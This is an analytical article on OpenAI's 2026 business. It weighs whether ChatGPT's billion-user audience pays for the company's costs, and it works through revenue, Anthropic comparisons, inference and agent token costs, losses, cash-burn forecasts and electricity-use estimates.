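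The argument is strongest for subscriptions, since most individual subscribers presumably started on the free plan. If ChatGPT gained 100 million weekly users and 7% of them subscribed at an average of $20 a month, those subscribers would pay about $1.7 billion a year, while ads shown to all 100 million would bring in around $100 million at August's rate. On these assumptions, most of a free user's value lies in the chance that they will subscribe.

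However, newcomers may be less likely to pay than earlier users, because ChatGPT has been growing fastest in poorer countries, where even Go is expensive for many people. The share of users who pay has still risen, which supports Friar's argument, but a cheaper plan and better paid features could also explain the rise.

There is less evidence for the claim about workplaces. OpenAI wrote in March that its consumer scale "becomes the front door for enterprise usage". Employees who use ChatGPT at home plausibly ask for it at work, but OpenAI hasn't published how many of its business customers came to it this way. It could test the claim by comparing sales to companies where many employees already had personal accounts with sales to similar companies where few did.

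### Slowing revenue

The opposing view is that the number of users is a poor guide to income. Revenue grew by almost 50% between the second and third quarters, while average weekly users rose by perhaps 10 to 15%. The difference came largely from businesses. OpenAI said in December that its enterprise revenue run rate had doubled during the third quarter.

Revenue growth then seems to have stopped. OpenAI ended November with a run rate of about $50 billion, the same as two months earlier, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). That was about 20% below internal expectations, which implies a target of roughly $62 billion.

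OpenAI's published user total also stayed at about 1.2 billion over those two months, so the flat revenue isn't good evidence that revenue and user numbers have stopped moving together. The Journal's sources partly blamed the poor reception of GPT-6.2, but that model came out in November, so it can't explain October's revenue. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, adds that customers hadn't increased their spending. Businesses paying by usage can stop increasing their spending even if the number of ChatGPT users keeps growing.

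The run rate is also unreliable. According to Landymore, OpenAI adds the revenue from active subscriptions to a yearly projection based on recent usage, so a busy few weeks can raise the whole year's figure. OpenAI declined to explain its method to Forlini. Sacra puts the run rate at $40 billion in July. A steady rise from there to $50 billion at the end of September would have produced about $11 billion of revenue in the quarter, but OpenAI reported $10 billion.

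### Anthropic's smaller audience

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, about 70% more than OpenAI's (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*). The table below compares both companies' revenue with Sensor Tower's May estimates of their monthly users.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, second quarter of 2026 | $6.7 billion | about $11.5 billion |
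| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $10 billion | $16.96 billion |
| Monthly users, May 2026 | 1.1 billion | 245 million |
| Third-quarter revenue per May user | $9 | $69 |

Claude probably had many more users by the third quarter, so $69 is too high. But to earn as little per user as OpenAI did, Anthropic would have needed almost 1.9 billion monthly users, far more than Sensor Tower estimated for ChatGPT.

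The two companies also count revenue differently. When a customer buys Claude through a cloud company such as Amazon, Anthropic records the full price as revenue and the cloud company's share as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of some similar sales. The effect of this difference would have to be very large to make the two companies' revenues equal. For example, if half of Anthropic's sales went through partners that kept 30%, its revenue would still be $14.4 billion after subtracting their share.

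Anthropic's lead shows that an AI company can earn a lot of money without a huge free audience. It also weakens the "front door" argument, because OpenAI's business revenue was roughly $5 billion, only about 30% of Anthropic's total. But OpenAI might have sold less to businesses if fewer people knew ChatGPT, and the audience still provided close to half of OpenAI's revenue through subscriptions and ads.

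Anthropic's revenue grew 144% in the second quarter, when it overtook OpenAI. In the third quarter it grew 47%, almost the same as OpenAI's, so Anthropic isn't pulling further ahead either. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s CFO told staff it will go public in 2027, or sooner*, some OpenAI shareholders were already uneasy about the gap in August.

### Brockman's memo

On December 3, 2026, Brockman told OpenAI's staff in a memo that the number of users would no longer be the company's most important measure. The new measure is "time-discounted revenue", which values expected future revenue in today's money. He said the reason was that investors will examine OpenAI's finances more closely when it goes public, which it expects to do in 2027. The memo went out a day before the social media criticism of OpenAI's user count. Bloomberg saw the memo, and 凤凰网's *OpenAI筹备IPO* (2026) describes Bloomberg's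 report in detail.

The usual formula for such a value is

$$V = \sum_t \frac{R_t}{(1+d)^t}$$

where $R_t$ is the revenue expected $t$ years from now and $d$ is the yearly discount rate. Suppose one project would bring in $100 million in a year and another $115 million in two years. At a discount rate of 10%, they are worth $91 million and $95 million today, so the slower project wins. At 20%, they are worth $83 million and $80 million, and the faster one wins. Neither 凤凰网 nor Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO*, gives OpenAI's rate, but Brockman evidently favors quick returns. The memo told staff to plan most projects around six months rather than two years, with exceptions such as drug development.

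Brockman called weekly users a "proxy metric" that takes "a second step to turn into revenue". A project that attracted 100 million free users would add 100 million to the weekly count, while one that persuaded a million existing free users to subscribe to Plus would add nothing. Yet the new subscribers would pay $240 million a year, and the new free users would bring in about $100 million at August's rate of ad revenue.

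Under time-discounted revenue, the first team should still get some credit, because some of its new users would subscribe later. The amount depends on a forecast, and a team that wants its project approved has a reason to make that forecast optimistic. A weekly total includes duplicate accounts, but it is based on past use rather than a forecast.

OpenAI still plans to increase its weekly users, a person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg. Brockman also wants to use computing power more efficiently so that more of it can bring in revenue, according to the passage quoted by Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI Tells Staff Revenue Is Its New 'North Star' as IPO Nears*. Free users compete with paying customers for that computing power, and a measure based on revenue alone leaves out the cost of serving either group.

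## What serving a billion users costs

Showing a web page to one more person costs almost nothing, because the server only has to send another copy. ChatGPT has to compute each answer afresh, because people rarely ask the same thing in the same words after the same conversation. It runs on specialized chips, mostly graphics processors (GPUs), which are expensive to buy and use a lot of power.

OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency*, an engineering post published on July 29, 2026, explains how a model produces an answer. (The post also gives the figure of one billion active users, two days before Friar's essay.) The model first reads its input, which includes the user's message, the earlier conversation and OpenAI's own instructions. It can do this in one pass, keeping the intermediate results in memory. It then writes the answer one token at a time. Each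 token depends on the ones before it, so a 500-token answer normally takes about 500 more passes through the model.

OpenAI can reduce the computing needed to serve each message in several ways. A chip can run a pass of the model for many users at once. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in a single pass, which saves time when the draft is right. The system can also reuse saved results when two requests begin with the same text. But someone who sends twice as many similar messages still costs roughly twice as much to serve.

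Long answers are expensive because a model does more work to write a token than to read one. *The Compression Paradox in LLM Inference* (2026) assumes that writing a token takes three to five times as much energy. Many models also write out long reasoning before they answer, and users may never see most of it.

The size of the model can matter even more. *Energy Efficiency of Locally Deployed LLMs* (2026) compared small models on consumer hardware and found that one with 4 billion parameters, in reasoning mode, used 36 times as much energy per prompt as one with 0.5 billion. The paper attributes the difference to reasoning, but the larger model wrote only about 3.8 times as many tokens, so it must have used about 9.5 times as much energy per token, close to the eightfold difference in size.

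### The July price cuts

On July 30, 2026, OpenAI cut the API prices of two of its three GPT-5.6 models. The table uses the old prices quoted by Willison (2026) and the new ones from OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026). The last two columns give the price of one exchange with 1,000 tokens of input and 500 of output, a reasonable guess for a short conversation.

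| Model | Old price per million tokens, in and out | New price | One exchange, old | One exchange, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna, the smallest | $1 and $6 | $0.20 and $1.20 | 0.40¢ | 0.08¢ |
| Terra | $2.50 and $15 | $2 and $12 | 1.00¢ | 0.80¢ |
| Sol, the most capable | $5 and $30 | $5 and $30 | 2.00¢ | 2.00¢ |

At Luna's new price, an exchange with 1,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens costs $0.0008 (1,000 × $0.20 plus 500 × $1.20, divided by a million). The same exchange costs 25 times as much on Sol, or 2 cents. If Sol generated 3,000 tokens of reasoning before its 500-token answer, the price would rise to 11 cents.

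These prices are already out of date. At the prices Sacra lists for the newer models, the exchange costs 0.035 cents on GPT-6 Luna and 0.7 cents on GPT-6.1 Sol.

#### Where the savings came from

OpenAI attributed the cuts to greater efficiency. In a process led by people, GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the low-level programs that run the models on GPUs, which helped lower serving costs by 20%. It also ran hundreds of experiments on the small model that drafts its tokens, which raised the efficiency of token generation by more than 15%.

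These savings are too small to explain OpenAI's 80% cut to Luna's price. Even if both applied fully to Luna, its cost would fall by only about 30% (0.8 ÷ 1.15 ≈ 0.70). The 15% gain also came from work on Sol's own draft model, and Sol's price stayed the same. OpenAI says that better distribution of requests between machines also "dramatically reduced" costs, but gives no number.

Competition probably explains part of the gap. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) notes that the cuts came three weeks after the launch and that cheap Chinese models had put pressure on both OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Quartz, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's leaders spent weeks considering price cuts because they worried that Anthropic would make Claude cheaper. OpenAI may have accepted a smaller profit on Luna, or it may have set the original price high. At the new price, it has to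 sell five times as many Luna tokens to earn the same revenue.

#### Why agents cost so much more

A chatbot usually answers a message with one request to the model. Codex and ChatGPT Work may need dozens, because the model has to open a file, read it, make a change, run a test and so on. Each request contains everything that came before. If the first has $C$ tokens of input and each later one adds $a$ tokens, the model receives this many input tokens over $n$ requests:

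$$nC + a\,\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

A task of 30 requests that starts with 10,000 tokens and adds 2,000 with each further request uses 1.17 million input tokens, which would cost $5.85 at the normal price of GPT-5.6 Sol. But only 68,000 of those tokens are new. OpenAI charges a tenth of the normal price to reuse saved text and 1.25 times the normal price to save it, so the input costs about $0.98 if the system reuses everything it can. Writing 500 tokens per request adds $0.45, which brings the total to $1.43, about 70 times as much as the single exchange.

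### What a user costs OpenAI

Most of the billion users never pay API prices. Free users pay nothing, and subscribers pay a fixed monthly fee that OpenAI left unchanged in July. The API price cuts helped subscribers a little, because using Terra and Luna in Codex and ChatGPT Work now takes up less of their allowance.

API prices can still give a rough upper limit on what a free user costs, as long as OpenAI doesn't sell tokens at a loss. If a free user has 90 exchanges a month like the one in the table, those exchanges would cost 7 cents on Luna and 72 cents on Terra at the July prices. ChatGPT's ads were bringing in revenue at an annual rate of $3 billion by December, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by 박 (2026) in *오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아*. Divided among about 1.1 billion users who don't pay, that is 23 cents a month each. So whether ads cover the cost of a free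 user could depend on which model answers, and OpenAI hasn't published how it divides free users' messages between models.

*OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026) reports the company's actual spending, using audited documents that the Financial Times also verified.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $3.7 billion | $13.07 billion |
| Cost of revenue | $2.65 billion | $7.5 billion |
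| Research and development | $7.81 billion | $19.18 billion |
| Sales and marketing | $1.11 billion | $5.73 billion |
| General and administrative | $0.91 billion | $1.57 billion |
| Operating loss | $8.78 billion | $20.92 billion |

Cost of revenue is what a company spends on delivering its product, which for OpenAI should mostly be the cost of running the models. ChatGPT averaged about 630 million weekly users in 2025, so OpenAI's cost of revenue was about $12 per user that year, or $1 a month. That average includes businesses that use the API heavily, so a typical free user must have cost less.

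The $12 average could be too low if OpenAI counted some of the cost of free users as marketing, as companies sometimes do. Adding the entire marketing expense would raise the average to $21. The true figure is probably much nearer $12, because Microsoft, one of OpenAI's main suppliers of computing, received only $0.53 billion of the marketing expense, compared with $6.05 billion of the cost of revenue.

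OpenAI's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of revenue, was 43% in 2025, up from 28% in 2024. Across all customers, revenue therefore more than covered the cost of running the models. Research was by far the largest expense, but even without it OpenAI would have had an operating loss of about $1.7 billion, because marketing and administration cost more than the gross profit.

Some reports say OpenAI lost $21 billion in 2025 and others $38.5 billion. The larger number is the net loss, which includes accounting charges from the company's conversion to a for-profit structure. The operating loss is a better guide to the cost of running the business.

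### Does adoption pay for investment?

In OpenAI's July 31 essay, Friar argues that better models attract more users, more users support more investment, and more investment makes the models better and cheaper to run. Friar made much the same argument in January, and in July cites the one billion figure as evidence that this cycle is working.

#### From better models to more users

The first step is plausible but hard to prove from the user totals, which rose slowly for nine months and then quickly for two. The best recent evidence is the poor reception of GPT-6.2, which sources partly blamed for OpenAI's flat revenue in the autumn. One early tester quoted by Forlini "genuinely hated" parts of the model and preferred an Anthropic model for coding. If a weak model holds back spending, a strong one presumably encourages it, but this evidence concerns paying customers more than the wider audience.

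#### From more users to more investment

The second step is the weakest, at least if adoption itself is supposed to provide the money. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI had $10 billion in revenue and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. The adjusted figure leaves out $2.6 billion in stock-based pay, according to 金融界. Including it, the loss was $13.5 billion and total costs were $23.5 billion, so revenue covered about 43% of costs. Anthropic's operating loss that quarter was $567 million.

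Dina reports that OpenAI's adjusted loss fell from 150% of revenue in the second quarter to 109% in the third. The loss still grew in dollars, because revenue rose by $3.3 billion while adjusted costs rose by $4.1 billion, or about $1.24 for each extra dollar of revenue.

Some of those costs are for computing that OpenAI hopes to sell later, so this doesn't prove that new customers are unprofitable. It does mean that investors are still paying for much of the growth. The company's forecasts have also changed a lot within a year:

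| Forecast | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Cash burn in 2026 | $25 billion, February | $45 billion, December |
| Cash burn, 2026 to 2030 | $305 billion, May | $278 billion, July |
| Computing costs to 2030 | $600 billion, February | $856 billion, July |

Cash burn is the amount a company spends beyond what it takes in. 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 今年现金消耗预计达 450 亿美元*, reports that OpenAI is expected to burn $45 billion in 2026 and attributes the rise mainly to computing contracts and hardware development, including OpenAI's own chip and a consumer device. OpenAI burned $8 billion in 2025 and only $3.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, so most of the increase was expected later in the year.

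The July figures show higher computing costs but lower cash burn. Stan (2026) explains in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* that both are possible because partners finance much of the construction. Stan also warns that the July computing figure covers "computing power and infrastructure", while the February one was described only as compute, so part of the increase may come from a wider definition.

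According to 凤凰网's *AI太烧钱* (2026), the July presentation forecast total revenue of $840 billion from 2026 to 2030. Computing and infrastructure alone would cost $16 billion more. 박 reports that about $750 billion of computing costs are already committed, which makes them harder to cut if users or revenue grow more slowly than planned.

*OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026) reports that OpenAI expects to burn another $40 billion in 2027 while its revenue triples from $35 billion to $105 billion. The autumn plateau is unlikely to keep OpenAI from reaching the 2026 figure, because a $50 billion run rate gives $12.5 billion in the fourth quarter and about $35 billion for the year. The 2027 forecast is much harder to meet, because revenue would have to average more than twice its current rate over the year.

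OpenAI tells its critics that it is "still in the very early stages" of what the technology can earn. It points to its growing ad and enterprise businesses and to new cybersecurity products. It also says its cash, more than $130 billion at the end of September, lets it plan for the long term. At the burn rate forecast for 2027, the cash would last a little over three years.

That answers the fear that OpenAI will soon run out of money, but leaves open whether adoption will eventually pay for the investment. Investors seem less sure than they were that it will. OpenAI has had trouble completing a $20 billion funding round, even after lowering the amount and the valuation it wanted. It also has no credit rating from the major agencies, which makes borrowing expensive.

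Friar's essay allows for outside money, listing private capital and partnerships alongside revenue. It also describes user growth as one of several kinds of evidence for deciding what to build. On that reading, having a billion users helps persuade investors to provide money, as investors have done so far. The cycle then depends on investors' confidence as well as on customers.

#### From more investment to cheaper models

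The evidence for the last step is better. OpenAI says Luna performs about as well as the best models of a year earlier at roughly 6% of the cost per task. This is the company's own comparison, but steep price cuts at several AI companies also suggest that costs have fallen.

It is less clear how much of this came from large investments. In one of Friar's examples, Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzles for AI agents, rose from 13.3% to 38.3% while it used a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI had changed only the software around the model so that the model kept more of its earlier reasoning, which takes good engineers but no new data center.

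OpenAI's first chip for running models, called Jalapeño, required a large investment. Friar wrote in September that it produced 1.5 to 1.9 times as many tokens per watt at peak as the commercial systems tested. The tests used three public models and the chips' rated power, so the gain in everyday use could differ. OpenAI planned to start using the chip by the end of 2026.

Cheaper tokens also may not lower OpenAI's total costs. If the cost per token halves but people switch from short chats to agents that use 70 times as many tokens, OpenAI's costs rise. Competition can also lead OpenAI to pass the savings on to customers, as probably happened with Luna.

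### Electricity

The usual starting point for estimating ChatGPT's electricity use is a figure that Altman gave in June 2025, quoted by Willison (2025). Altman put the average query at 0.34 watt-hours, about what an oven uses in a little over a second. That summer, people were sending ChatGPT roughly 2.5 billion messages a day, which comes to 850 megawatt-hours. Dividing by 24 hours gives the average power:

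$$\frac{2.5 \times 10^9 \times 0.34\ \text{Wh}}{24\ \text{h}} \approx 35\ \text{MW}$$

That is about as much as 30,000 American households use, based on the average in Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use?*. Each user accounts for only a little over one watt-hour a day.

Altman didn't say how OpenAI calculated the number. BGR's *How Much Energy Does Each ChatGPT Prompt Really Use?* says that it is unclear which models the average covers, and that OpenAI released GPT-5 two months later. Outside estimates suggested that GPT-5 could use up to 8.6 times as much power per query as GPT-4. It is also unclear whether Altman included cooling and other overhead. Ritchie's *How much electricity does AI consume?* says that GPUs can account for as little as half of a large data center's energy, so a figure for the chips alone could be half the true total.

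Still, independent estimates for short text queries are similar. Epoch AI, a research group, arrived at 0.3 watt-hours. Global Footprint Network's *QUESTION re energy consumption of AI for report* (2026) explains that an older estimate of 3 watt-hours assumed older chips and 2,000 tokens of output. Ordinary chats in 2023 produced far less output than that, but 2,000 tokens isn't unusual for a model that reasons before answering.

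The most useful update comes from Microsoft researchers, Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues, in *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling*. According to IntuitionLabs, they estimated a median of 0.31 watt-hours for a typical query and 3.91 for a long reasoning answer. The number of messages needs updating too, to about 4.5 billion a day if each user still sends as many as in 2025. The total then depends on how many of the answers are long:

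| Long reasoning answers | Average per message | Energy per day | Average power |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.31 Wh | 1,380 MWh | 58 MW |
| 10% | 0.67 Wh | 2,990 MWh | 124 MW |
| 30% | 1.39 Wh | 6,200 MWh | 258 MW |

OpenAI doesn't publish the share of long answers, so the true figure could be anywhere in this range or outside it. Even if only one answer in ten is long, the total more than doubles.

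These figures cover only chat messages, and agents could easily use as much energy again. Suppose each of the 35 million weekly users of Codex and ChatGPT Work ran five tasks a week, each task took 30 requests, and each request used as much energy as a long reasoning answer. The agents would then draw about 122 megawatts, nearly as much as the middle row gives for the messages of all 1.2 billion users. The numbers of tasks and requests are invented, but they aren't extreme for people who use agents at work.

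Images probably add less. People were making 1.5 billion a week in November, which would take about 9 megawatts at an assumed 1 watt-hour each. Video takes far more per request, because a ten-second clip at 24 frames a second has 240 frames, and the model has to keep them consistent with each other. The API also processes text, about 22 trillion tokens a day in March, which is around four times as many as ChatGPT would have handled if each message involved 1,500 tokens.

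OpenAI's total computing power is far larger than any of these estimates. Friar put it at about 1.9 gigawatts in 2025, more than 50 times the 35 megawatts for messages. Friar's figure is probably the capacity of OpenAI's data centers, which don't run at full power all the time.

Training and research take up much of the rest. In 2025 OpenAI paid Microsoft $10.59 billion for research and development, which Zitron believes was mostly for training models, and $6.05 billion toward the cost of revenue. If electricity were divided in the same proportions, serving customers would account for about 36% of the 1.9 gigawatts, or nearly 700 megawatts. This estimate is rough, since the payments may cover other things, but it suggests that chat messages used only a small part of even the power needed to serve customers.

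Once OpenAI decides to train a model, the training uses the same amount of electricity whether a million people use the model or a billion.
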